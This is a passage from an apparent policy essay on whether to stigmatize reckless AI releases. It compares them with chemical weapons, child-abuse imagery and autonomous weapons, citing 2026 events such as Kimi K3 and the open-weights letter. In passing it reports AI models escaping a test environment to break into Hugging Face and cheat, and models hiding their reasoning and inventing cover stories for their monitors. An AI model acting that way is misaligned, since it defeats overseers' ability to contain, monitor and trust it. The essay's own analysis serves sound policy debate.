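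Whether publishing K3 was reckless depends on which models it is compared with. At least four closed models could already complete the same attack, but their developers can screen requests and close accounts. K3 was a clear advance among open models. A month earlier, the best open model at hacking was GLM-5.2, which had reached only step 11 on average.

K3's lack of guardrails alarmed national security officials, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. In public, though, American officials mostly accused Moonshot of theft, saying it had copied Fable through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, while the administration still supported open models in general (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)).

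吕 (2026) reported in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* that Huang Zhenxin, a Moonshot executive, denied the charge and credited K3's performance to original design work. Even Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, doubted that distillation could explain how good the model was.

Some officials wanted to go further. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from using their models without a license. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues blocked these plans because they feared they would hurt innovation, but K3 revived them, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

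### The open letter

Twenty-five companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter on July 24 asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" (Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026)). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had been warning Washington that same week about the risks of powerful open models. Ball had described a world dominated by open models as "a dystopian hellscape", though he later said he was not asking the government to discourage Chinese AI.

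*Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) recounts that the names missing from the letter soon got more attention than the letter itself. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend. The letter had more than 270 signatories by August 3, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). This resembles one of Finnemore and Sikkink's cascades, but the norm that spread was a defense of openness.

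The signatories argue that open models make AI cheaper, help small companies compete, and let customers control their own data. They admit that a developer loses control of published weights and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they say attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models. They also think that outsiders who can examine a model will find flaws its developer missed, and that relying on a few closed systems is dangerous because any of them can fail or be breached.

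An incident earlier that month supports their point about defenders. During a security test, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

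Amodei replied on July 27 in a post published by Anthropic. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do little to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed with much of the letter but disputed its claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thought even China might agree to them.

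The Hugging Face investigation doesn't resolve Amodei's worry about biology, because a company can repair its software much faster than a country can vaccinate its people. The two sides are closer on testing than their quarrel suggested, since both favor rigorous evaluation. But the signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants the tests done before release. This difference in timing is serious because nobody can recall published weights.

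Both sides also had money at stake. Shepard (2026) points out that Nvidia sells more chips if more organizations run their own models, and according to 吕 the company planned to spend $26 billion over five years developing open models. The investment firms among the signatories fund start-ups that could not afford to train a large model. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the companies' value depended on charging high prices for closed models. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield Anthropic from competition but said this had never been his goal.

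Whoever is right, these motives make a stigma harder to establish, because people can dismiss a warning as an attempt to hold back competitors. As with the Soviet proposals to ban the bomb, people take a warning more seriously when others with less to gain repeat it. On July 28 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, petitioned the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" AI development. Their petition may be harder to dismiss, although many of them presumably own shares in their employers.

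### Who lost face

Anthropic drew most of the backlash in the dispute over open weights. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused it of using safety to protect its business, and Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, criticized it too (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic's Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir's Karp*). Masnick joked that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open models good. In mid-August, Sacks was still calling Amodei's ambitions "hubristic" (Fortune, 2026).

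Anthropic does not seem to have lost much business over the criticism. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and corporate customers kept paying its high prices, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The article attributes some of the company's isolation to its confrontational manner and earlier fights with the Pentagon and the White House, so the open letter was only part of the cause.

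Moonshot told investors that it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months, according to a Bloomberg report cited in thezvi's *On Kimi K3*. Two days after K3 appeared, Chinese open models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI systems, so developers were not avoiding such models in general (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). In August the White House published a framework for AI security that left out open models.

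Moonshot denied copying an American model, and Anthropic denied wanting a ban. Both evidently thought those accusations would hurt them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, felt no need to excuse the use of K3 and told Axios that people should use excellent open models.

Moonshot addressed the danger three months later, in October, when it announced a successor, K3.1 Pro. It had removed data related to hacking from the new model's training. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without these precautions. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

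Finnemore and Sikkink treat this kind of justification as evidence of a norm. But China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools only a week earlier, so Moonshot may have had regulators in mind. Moonshot's standard is also lenient. K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than K3, and a company could keep publishing ever more dangerous weights as long as somebody else had a stronger model.

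### Models that companies held back in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic refused to release its Mythos Preview model to the public until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities. Mythos could find tens of thousands of software flaws and write the code to exploit them, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI was preparing a similar model for a small set of companies. Researchers had mocked OpenAI for withholding GPT-2 when the harm was mostly hypothetical, but Anthropic could point to specific things Mythos could do.

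By June, Anthropic and OpenAI were moving towards selective access, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls it. They choose which security specialists may use their strongest hacking models, so they can restrict a model and still earn money from it.

The US government forced some of the other restrictions. It asked OpenAI to limit its next release, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). After Anthropic disputed the seriousness of a security flaw the White House had pointed out, export controls kept the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks.

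In August OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical", a risk threshold in the company's safety rules. OpenAI was also rewriting those rules, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On September 1 it said Astra had reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. It still planned to release the model broadly, but at first only trusted testers would be able to use its strongest hacking abilities, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported.

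Not every unreleased model is an example of restraint. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, but described it as one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains and tests. Its staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

By November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on Axios's conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said the newest models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or made up a cover story for the people monitoring them. Employees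 were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. It also warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The attack on Hugging Face, which involved unreleased OpenAI models, supports this warning.

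### Conscience, law or business

A company might hold back a model because its leaders think releasing it would be wrong, because they fear regulators and lawsuits, or because a disaster would be bad for business. All three motives favored caution in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to attract investors and convince governments that their models were safe, and a large attack using a newly released model would have hurt both efforts. Liability was also a growing worry. A Massachusetts bill that Anthropic supported would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

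The Astra delay is some evidence that OpenAI cared about more than appearances. It slowed down while its closest competitor, Anthropic, was saying that Anthropic's most capable models needed no pause if the company followed its planned safeguards. But OpenAI later announced the critical rating and the broad release together. It is hard to imagine a government announcing in one statement that it had built a germ weapon and would share most of it. OpenAI evidently saw the rating as a risk to manage and did not expect it to make the release shameful.

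The employees Mills describes seem closer to objecting on moral grounds, since some of them want to stop training models altogether, even though that would obviously hurt their own work. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had similar doubts, and nearly all of them stayed on the project. Axios does not name the employees, and a colleague who wants to release a model has little to fear from anonymous disapproval.

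Business prudence and some government pressure can explain most of what the companies did in 2026. If a competitor released an equally dangerous model and prospered, a company that was only being prudent would probably do the same, so refusing to follow would be better evidence of a moral prohibition.

### Sexual images of children

AI-generated sexual images of children carry a much stronger stigma than any other product of AI. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child abuse, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month, of which its analysts judged nearly 3,000 criminal. The offenders mostly used openly published image models, which they could run at home without anyone screening their requests.

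In December 2023 a Stanford researcher, David Thiel, found that LAION-5B, a public dataset developers had used to train image models, linked to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child abuse. The German nonprofit behind the dataset took it offline and published a cleaned version the following year. In April 2024 OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Stability AI and several other companies promised to keep such material out of their training data and to evaluate their models for child safety before releasing them. These commitments are very close to a rule against reckless release, but they cover only one kind of harm.

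By August 2025, about 45 US states had made AI-generated or computer-edited images of child abuse a crime. In February 2025, the British government introduced a bill that would make it a crime to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to make such images, punishable by up to five years in prison.

In a scandal at the start of 2026, Elon Musk responded differently to AI-made images of adults and of children. Users of the social network X had found that Grok, a chatbot from his company xAI, would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualized images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk responded with laughing emojis to pictures of famous adults, including himself, in bikinis. But he denied knowing of any naked images of minors, saying there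 were "literally zero".

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, regulators in several countries opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature. xAI announced $20 billion in new funding during the scandal, so investors seem to have been less concerned, although they had presumably agreed to invest before it began.

The stigma took hold quickly because it extended an old one. Real photographs of child abuse were already illegal in most countries, and the police, charities and technology companies had systems to find and remove them. Campaigners only had to argue that a realistic fake belonged in the same class, which is easy when the fake shows a real child's face. The harm is also direct. Making such a picture is terrible in itself, whereas a model that can hack does no damage until somebody uses it to attack.

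AI-generated sexual images of children also have no legitimate customers, whereas Hugging Face needed a model that could handle attack code. No group of companies has published a letter defending the ability to make these images. Whether free speech protects them is still disputed in law. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography, partly because making it involved no real child. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin ruled that the Constitution protected a man's private possession of obscene AI-generated images in his home, but let other charges against him stand.

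Such a strict prohibition can hinder safety work, because a developer who tests whether a model will produce these images may commit a crime if it does. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved organizations run such tests legally.

The stigma falls much more heavily on people who make the images than on companies that publish general-purpose models. Stability AI released the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022, and two months later it announced $101 million in new funding. That November it filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2, and many users complained. Offenders could keep using the earlier versions.

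## What would a campaign to stigmatize reckless release need, and should there be one?

Nobody has run a large campaign against reckless release specifically, but two efforts are close enough to learn from. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, wants people to shame everyone who builds advanced AI. A coalition of activists has spent more than a decade trying to outlaw weapons that choose their own targets.

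### The case for ostracizing AI developers

Miller wants to stop companies from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work, because he thinks it could lead to human extinction. His target is much wider than reckless release, since he would condemn a company for building AGI even if it tested the system thoroughly and never let an outsider use it.

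Miller argues that a law against building AGI would need police and officials willing to use force against people with strong reasons to break it. He thinks they won't do that for a rule they don't find morally compelling. Stigma would also make violations easier to detect, because people who regard the work as evil would report a neighbor or colleague who did it. He says governments found it fairly easy to ban gas after the First World War because the public was already outraged.

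The history of gas is less straightforward, since the first ban came before any army had gas weapons and the total ban came only in the 1990s. Miller's more general point, that law and stigma support each other, fits this history better. Each treaty gave later campaigners a rule to cite, and public dislike of gas gave governments a reason to keep signing treaties.

Miller expects stigma to slow AI by cutting off talent, money and respectability. He thinks AI researchers would take disgrace badly because they are used to admiration and high pay, and that most could find other good jobs in computing. Investors who avoid tobacco and arms might avoid AI too, and lawyers, banks and landlords might turn AI companies away. In 2023 he predicted that mass unemployment, sexual uses of AI or AI-assisted violence could set off such a backlash, which he insists must be peaceful.

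In *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working*, Miller asks critics to call AGI developers evil and shun them, and he includes the safety staff at AI companies. He argues that people judge individuals more readily than abstract forces, so nobody will believe a warning about extinction from someone who stays friendly with those causing the danger. He would let developers who have suffered enough shame redeem themselves by blowing the whistle on their former employers.

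### What Miller's critics said

Some of Miller's readers thought AI was too broad a target. People who are angry about a chatbot that undresses women will blame the company that made it, and reputable companies will condemn it too. The Grok scandal went much this way, with governments blocking or investigating that one chatbot. Investors haven't behaved as Miller hoped either, since the scandal did not stop xAI from raising money.

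Other readers wanted to condemn the work but not the people doing it. One cited a story from the Talmud in which a rabbi's wife tells him to pray for an end to sins, not sinners. A researcher whom critics have called evil has little reason to keep listening to them and finds it harder to change his mind gradually. Miller answered that a decade of polite conversation had achieved nothing and that AI companies were paying people enough to ignore their consciences.

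An OpenAI employee who works on alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend, joined the discussion as one of the people Miller wanted to shame. He doubted that shaming would work and was disgusted that other participants had brought up Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. A target of shaming would probably call it useless even if it worked. But shunning only works on people who want the respect of those doing it, and AI developers mostly socialize with each other.

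One reader also questioned the timing, arguing that a small group that calls a popular industry evil forces bystanders to take sides, and that many will side with the industry. Miller replied that most people are already worried about AI but don't know how many others agree. In one survey, 55 percent of Americans said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 12 percent disagreed. People can worry about AI without condemning it, but the psychologist Oldemburgo de Mello finds that attitudes to AI have been turning from matters of preference into matters of good and evil. That shift may not help a campaign against reckless release, because someone who thinks all AI is wicked sees no difference between a company that tests its models and one that doesn't.

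The last objection was that stigma can become partisan. At a national conservative conference in 2025, Miller called AI developers "traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith", according to *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*. A reader who otherwise liked his strategy pointed out that liberals might start defending AI because conservatives hated it. Miller said he tries to appeal to each audience's own values, such as the dignity of work for conservatives and economic inequality for liberals. This is ordinary coalition building, but it fails if the second audience hears what he told the first. In the United States, the weapons taboos mostly avoided becoming partisan. Nixon, a conservative president, gave up germ weapons, as liberal scientists had been asking him to do.

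Miller's argument about enforcement doesn't depend on ostracizing anyone, and it applies to narrower rules than his. A law requiring tests before release would also work better if developers were ashamed to break it.

### The campaign against killer robots

Autonomous weapons find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Software makes them autonomous, so the effort to ban them is the closest test of whether campaigners can stigmatize software.

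AI researchers called for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control" in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*, released at a conference in July 2015. They compared themselves with chemists and biologists, most of whom "have no interest" in building chemical or biological weapons and who have broadly supported the treaties against them. They also worried that others would "tarnish their field" and provoke a backlash against useful AI. By January 2016, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed, according to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that leads the campaign.

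The comparison gives chemists too much credit, since the American Chemical Society lobbied against the Geneva Protocol and thousands of scientists worked willingly on chemical and biological weapons. But researchers in a field can develop moral objections late, and self-interest can help. If they fear that a colleague's conduct will damage the whole field's reputation, they have an added reason to restrain that colleague.

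The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with two that succeeded, against blinding laser weapons and against land mines. They concluded that the activists had copied methods that did not suit their subject. Land mines were easy to recognize and caused a typical injury. Field hospitals counted the amputations, photographers showed the victims, and campaigners published lists of governments that supported or opposed a ban. But engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and a soldier may be able to switch it on or off. A drone that picks its own target can look exactly like one with a human pilot, and its victims have the same wounds. Lawfare noted that people were still debating what counted as an autonomous weapon years into the campaign.

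The name "killer robots" brought publicity, but it also made the weapons sound like science fiction, which let governments call a ban premature. The campaign's main legal argument was that the machines could not tell soldiers from civilians. Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that this argument makes the weapons acceptable once they can make that distinction. They would rather argue that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They also suggest asking governments to guarantee human control over every weapon, which avoids having to define a forbidden class.

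The laser ban is the more encouraging precedent. Governments agreed on it in 1995, before any army had put the weapons into general use, so there were hardly any victims to show the public, but most people could imagine going blind. The Red Cross had spent several years bringing doctors, lawyers and weapons experts together. The United States opposed a ban at first but became a leading supporter. It helped that the weapons had little military value and that the rule was narrow. It covers lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies could keep the ones they use to measure distances and guide bombs.

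Public opinion on autonomous weapons is negative but can change. In 2019 the campaign reported that 73 percent of people in a European poll favored a ban. In a 2016 survey experiment, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they heard that other countries or armed groups were doing so. They became much more willing to use them when that would protect American troops. Support for nuclear strikes also rises when soldiers' lives are at stake. In another experiment, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found more opposition to autonomous weapons among people who watched a lot of films about frightening armed machines. Science fiction may therefore help a campaign win public support, even though it hurts the campaign with diplomats.

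### Where the talks stood in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. The treaty's members traditionally decide by consensus, so one objector can block a decision. The campaigns against land mines and cluster munitions each left that forum after one failure and wrote a treaty elsewhere with willing governments, according to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*. The campaign against autonomous weapons stayed for a decade. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer thought it had too few supporters to leave, since only 30 states wanted a ban and no influential government was leading them.

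Support has since grown a great deal. On October 29, 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries wanted diplomats to finish a draft treaty in 2027, while the Peruvian ambassador responsible for the talks proposed 2028. Three weeks later, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 governments in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments to act at once to preserve human control over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

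The conference ended on November 21 with an agreement to hold talks aimed at regulating the weapons by 2028 (Reuters, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026). Journalists disagreed about the agreement's value. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presented it as a step forward, though countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant to accept binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the effort as stalled. Opposition from big arms producers had weakened the text, which left open whether any future rules would be binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

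About half the world's governments now say they want a treaty, well past the one-third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to start spreading quickly. The countries that build the weapons are still not among them, just as the nuclear-armed states have not joined the 2017 nuclear prohibition treaty. A campaign against reckless release would have the same problem if it persuaded a hundred governments but not the United States and China, where the leading developers are.

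### Where to draw the line on release

Campaigners need to say exactly what they want people to be ashamed of. "Reckless release" is too vague, since every developer will say its own release was careful. There are three obvious candidates for a clearer line.

| Candidate line | What outsiders can check | What it condemns unfairly | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open weights | Whether a company has published the weights | Harmless models | Hosted models with poor safeguards |
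| No release above a capability threshold | Test scores, if testers agree on them | Models that score high but add little real danger | Several models that each fall just below the threshold |
| No release without tests | Whether a test report exists | Weak models that nobody needed to test | A developer that finds a danger and releases anyway |

A ban on open weights would draw the clearest line. The nuclear taboo, which treats small warheads like large ones, shows that a crude line can last. But the ban would condemn a company for publishing a model it had tested and found harmless. The many companies behind the July 2026 letter would also oppose it from the start, as would researchers who depend on open models and whose support a campaign would need.

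Capability thresholds track the danger most closely. Testers might set one by measuring how much further novices with the model's help get in planning dangerous laboratory work than novices with only a search engine. But a score depends partly on the testers, because a team with better tools or more time may get a model to do things that an earlier team could not. A company can therefore cross the threshold without knowing it.

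Lawmakers sometimes judge a model by the computing power used to train it instead of testing what it can do. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Anyone with access to the training records can check that number, but it becomes a worse guide to danger as developers learn to train capable models with less computing.

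A duty to test resembles Rosert and Sauer's advice on autonomous weapons because it sets out what developers must do, so nobody has to define a forbidden kind of model. The duty is too weak by itself, because a company like the hypothetical Birch could test its model, find a danger and publish the model anyway.

A workable rule might combine the duty to test with a threshold:

*Nobody should open a new model to the public until an outside team has tried to make it dangerous and has published a summary of what it found. Nobody should publish the weights if that team could turn the model into substantial help for a mass attack.*

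The rule would need an exemption for models clearly weaker than ones already tested, so that a student who adapts a small model doesn't have to hire virologists to test it. The summary would leave out instructions an attacker could use.

The first sentence is clear enough to support a stigma, because a journalist can find out in an afternoon whether there is a report from an outside team. The second sentence still depends on the word "substantial". Kimi K3 would satisfy the first, since the British and American institutes tested it and published their results. People would argue about whether it satisfies the second, because K3 only occasionally completed the institutes' simulated attack. Campaigners would do better to shame developers for skipping the tests and leave disputes like the one over K3 to regulators.

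The first sentence would also cover some closed models, since it applies to any company that releases a new model to millions of subscribers based only on its own private tests. That makes it harder to dismiss as an attack on open models.

Rosert and Sauer's warning about arguments that lapse applies differently to AI release. If engineers invent safeguards that nobody can remove from published weights, much of the case against publishing a dangerous model disappears. That would be a defeat for a campaign seeking a permanent ban but a success for one against recklessness, because developers would have a safe way to publish.

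### Victims and messengers

No reckless release has had a recognizable victim yet. The break-in at Hugging Face harmed a company, and the models involved had not been released. If criminals use an open model to shut down a hospital's computers, patients may die, but investigators may never learn which model the criminals used, because altered copies are hard to trace.

The laser ban shows that a campaign can succeed before there are victims if people can easily imagine the injury. Most people have been in a hospital and can picture one with its records locked and its operations cancelled. After COVID-19, they can also easily imagine an engineered epidemic. A "dangerous capability" is harder to picture, and a campaign that used such terms would probably run into years of discussion over definitions, as diplomats did with autonomous weapons.

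The messengers may matter more. Companies that sell access to closed models are the worst messengers, because their warnings about open models also help their business. Developers who publish weights would be much more convincing. Z.AI, which released GLM-5.3 in stages, could fairly ask its rivals to do the same. Hugging Face has shown it will block a model it finds objectionable. The scientists who warned against mirror life were similarly credible because some of them gave up their own research.

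A campaign would also benefit from people who doubt the more dramatic predictions about AI. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, thinks that fears of superintelligence, or AI far beyond human abilities, are fantasy. He still calls OpenAI's experiments before the Hugging Face attack reckless, because the company removed the restrictions on a common kind of software agent and tested large numbers of them without proper containment. Critics could not credibly accuse him of exaggerating AI's power for profit. Matthew Meselson used similar reasoning in the 1960s when he took his petition to moderate scientists before liberal ones.

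Experienced campaigners consider this a challenging time for such work. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide that draws on several international campaigns, is subtitled "Strategies for campaigning in challenging times". It advises activists to adapt their messages, partners and targets, and to try harder.

### The moral appeals of 2026

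Some powerful institutions addressed the dangers of AI in 2026, but they condemned different things. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. Catholic World News reported that in October he told a group of scientists that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and that people must oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. He also said that many of the ethical principles are already known, but the institutions to apply them are missing.

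The pope was objecting to people who hand their moral responsibilities to machines. His objection fits autonomous weapons more closely than reckless release. A campaigner could extend it to release, because a developer who publishes dangerous weights and blames users for any harm is also disclaiming responsibility, but so far this is only a possible use of his words.

In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that runaway improvement in AI could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The essay describes a loss of control, which a company can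 cause without releasing anything.

The essay may still matter for release, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open models. Moonshot, one of those companies, can dismiss American criticism as commercial rivalry, but not criticism from the Chinese government. That government might have its own reasons for such criticism, as the Soviet government did when it called for a ban on the atomic bomb.

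Supporters of the bill to ban superintelligence condemn building it at all, as Miller condemns building AGI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public supports it. Such a rule would forbid a company to build superintelligence even if it never released it, but would not stop the company from publishing a less capable model that helps people make a virus.

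A joint campaign would be larger, and the people who make these appeals all believe that AI developers are risking other people's lives. But if campaigners call everything that worries them about AI "reckless", developers won't know how to avoid disgrace. The UN definition of weapons of mass destruction covered several kinds of weapon and still worked, because everyone knew which ones it covered.

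### What a stigma would cost

Stigma can drive dangerous work into hiding. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons program after signing the treaty against it. AI companies might likewise hide worrying test results, or keep powerful models inside the company, where outsiders can't examine them. The best reply is that a company can't hide a public release, and under the draft rule the lack of a report would itself be the offense. But this reply doesn't cover anonymous releases, which someone with a stolen or copied model could make without fear for their reputation, or the dangers of models that stay in the laboratory.

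A stigma might also punish the most candid companies. OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity, but a company that never ran the test would have had nothing to announce. If the public treats every such announcement as an admission of wrongdoing, companies will test less or choose easier tests. Campaigners would therefore have to praise developers who report a danger and hold the model back.

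Aviation offers a precedent for this. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, and regulators generally don't penalize an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. The arrangement depends on regulators keeping their promise. Nobody can make the same promise on behalf of the press or social media, so candor about AI would remain risky even if campaigners behaved well.

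Campaigners will be tempted to exaggerate, but they can best protect their credibility by claiming no more than the published tests show. The gas lobby's exaggerations helped to outlaw gas in the 1920s. Exaggeration is less likely to work for AI models, because millions of people can try one and see what it does. Researchers still remember that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 over harms that did not appear, and some people now bring up that story in response to every warning. Careful claims will often make for dull publicity, and the campaign may lose to a louder one that wants to ban far more.

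The most serious drawback is that the rule could favor companies already ahead. Expert testing is expensive, and a large company with a closed model can afford it more easily than a university or a start-up. Powerful countries have benefited from weapons norms in the same way, as the United States did when it gave up germ weapons but kept nuclear ones. Critics would therefore be right to ask who wrote a release norm and whether they stand to gain from it.

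Public testing institutes could reduce this cost by examining open models for free, as the British and American ones did with K3. The exemption for weaker models would spare most small developers, because few of them can train a model near the frontier. The rule would also have to apply to hosted models in practice, so that skipping outside tests hurt a famous company's reputation as much as an unknown one's. Even so, a company that can afford to train a leading model but not to secure a hosted version would be worse off than its richer rivals, and any safety rule that costs money creates some unfairness of this kind.

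### Whether to start before a disaster

A modest campaign against releasing untested models seems worthwhile despite these drawbacks, unlike one that shames everyone who works on AI. Developers can meet a demand for testing next month. The campaign would also strengthen laws that require testing, since employees are more likely to report a skipped test if they think skipping it is disgraceful.

Campaigners would have a better chance of directing public anger at the conduct that caused an AI disaster if they had a specific rule ready beforehand. Some people would rather wait until an attack has shown that the danger is real. The public would be much angrier then, but might blame the wrong target, such as all open models or all Chinese ones. When nerve gas killed the sheep in Utah in 1968, Meselson and his colleagues had already spent years working out what they wanted the government to give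 up.

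## Where does the comparison fail for cheap, dual-use software?

AI models differ from weapons in ways that make a stigma harder to build and easier to evade. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, in which the same differences recur. AI is software, so outsiders struggle to monitor it. It improves quickly, and private companies lead the work, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. According to several of the works, people also lack the shared sense of danger that followed Hiroshima.

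That last contrast overstates how much people objected to the bombing in 1945, when most Americans approved of it. The other differences are real, but Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The works she reviewed mostly concern strategy, institutions and safety rules, and pay little attention to shame.

### From a release to an attack

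An army that uses gas injures people itself, but a published model injures people only when someone else decides to attack with it, and its developer can sincerely condemn the attacker.

Suppliers sometimes share the stigma of a weapon's use. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq an industrial chemical that is also used to make mustard gas. But van Anraat knew who his customer was, while a company that publishes model weights doesn't know who will download them, and most of the people who do mean no harm.

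Attacks are also hard to trace to a particular model. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers combined hacking frameworks, which let a model plan and carry out a break-in, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorized access to company-hosted models, so closed models probably contributed too. Attackers reportedly used one of the frameworks in an October attack on the European Commission. Martin names six frameworks but no model, so a reader could not tell which developer to blame.

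These attacks are also unlikely to cause much outrage. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. People tend to blame victims who neglected basic precautions, and most of the victims here are organizations.

Terrorism produces more recognizable victims. The counterterrorism group Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant and linked them to more than 70 deaths, according to *Guardrails Under Test*. But the cases involve at least 11 tools, not all of them open models, and the count does not show that any attack would have failed without AI.

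The group also put harmful requests to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 answers. About a third gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. Each test was a single question with no follow-up, so a persistent user would probably get more. The safest models were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3 from Abu Dhabi, which is open. That result would weaken a campaign that blamed openness for everything. But two models whose safety training had been deliberately removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests, and only publishing the weights lets anyone make that kind of change.

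### Useful products and admired companies

Nobody needed mustard gas to do their job, but open models are useful every day, even to people who worry about them. The British testing institute AISI relies on open weights for some of its own safety research, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. People who depend on such models won't come to see publishing one as unthinkable.

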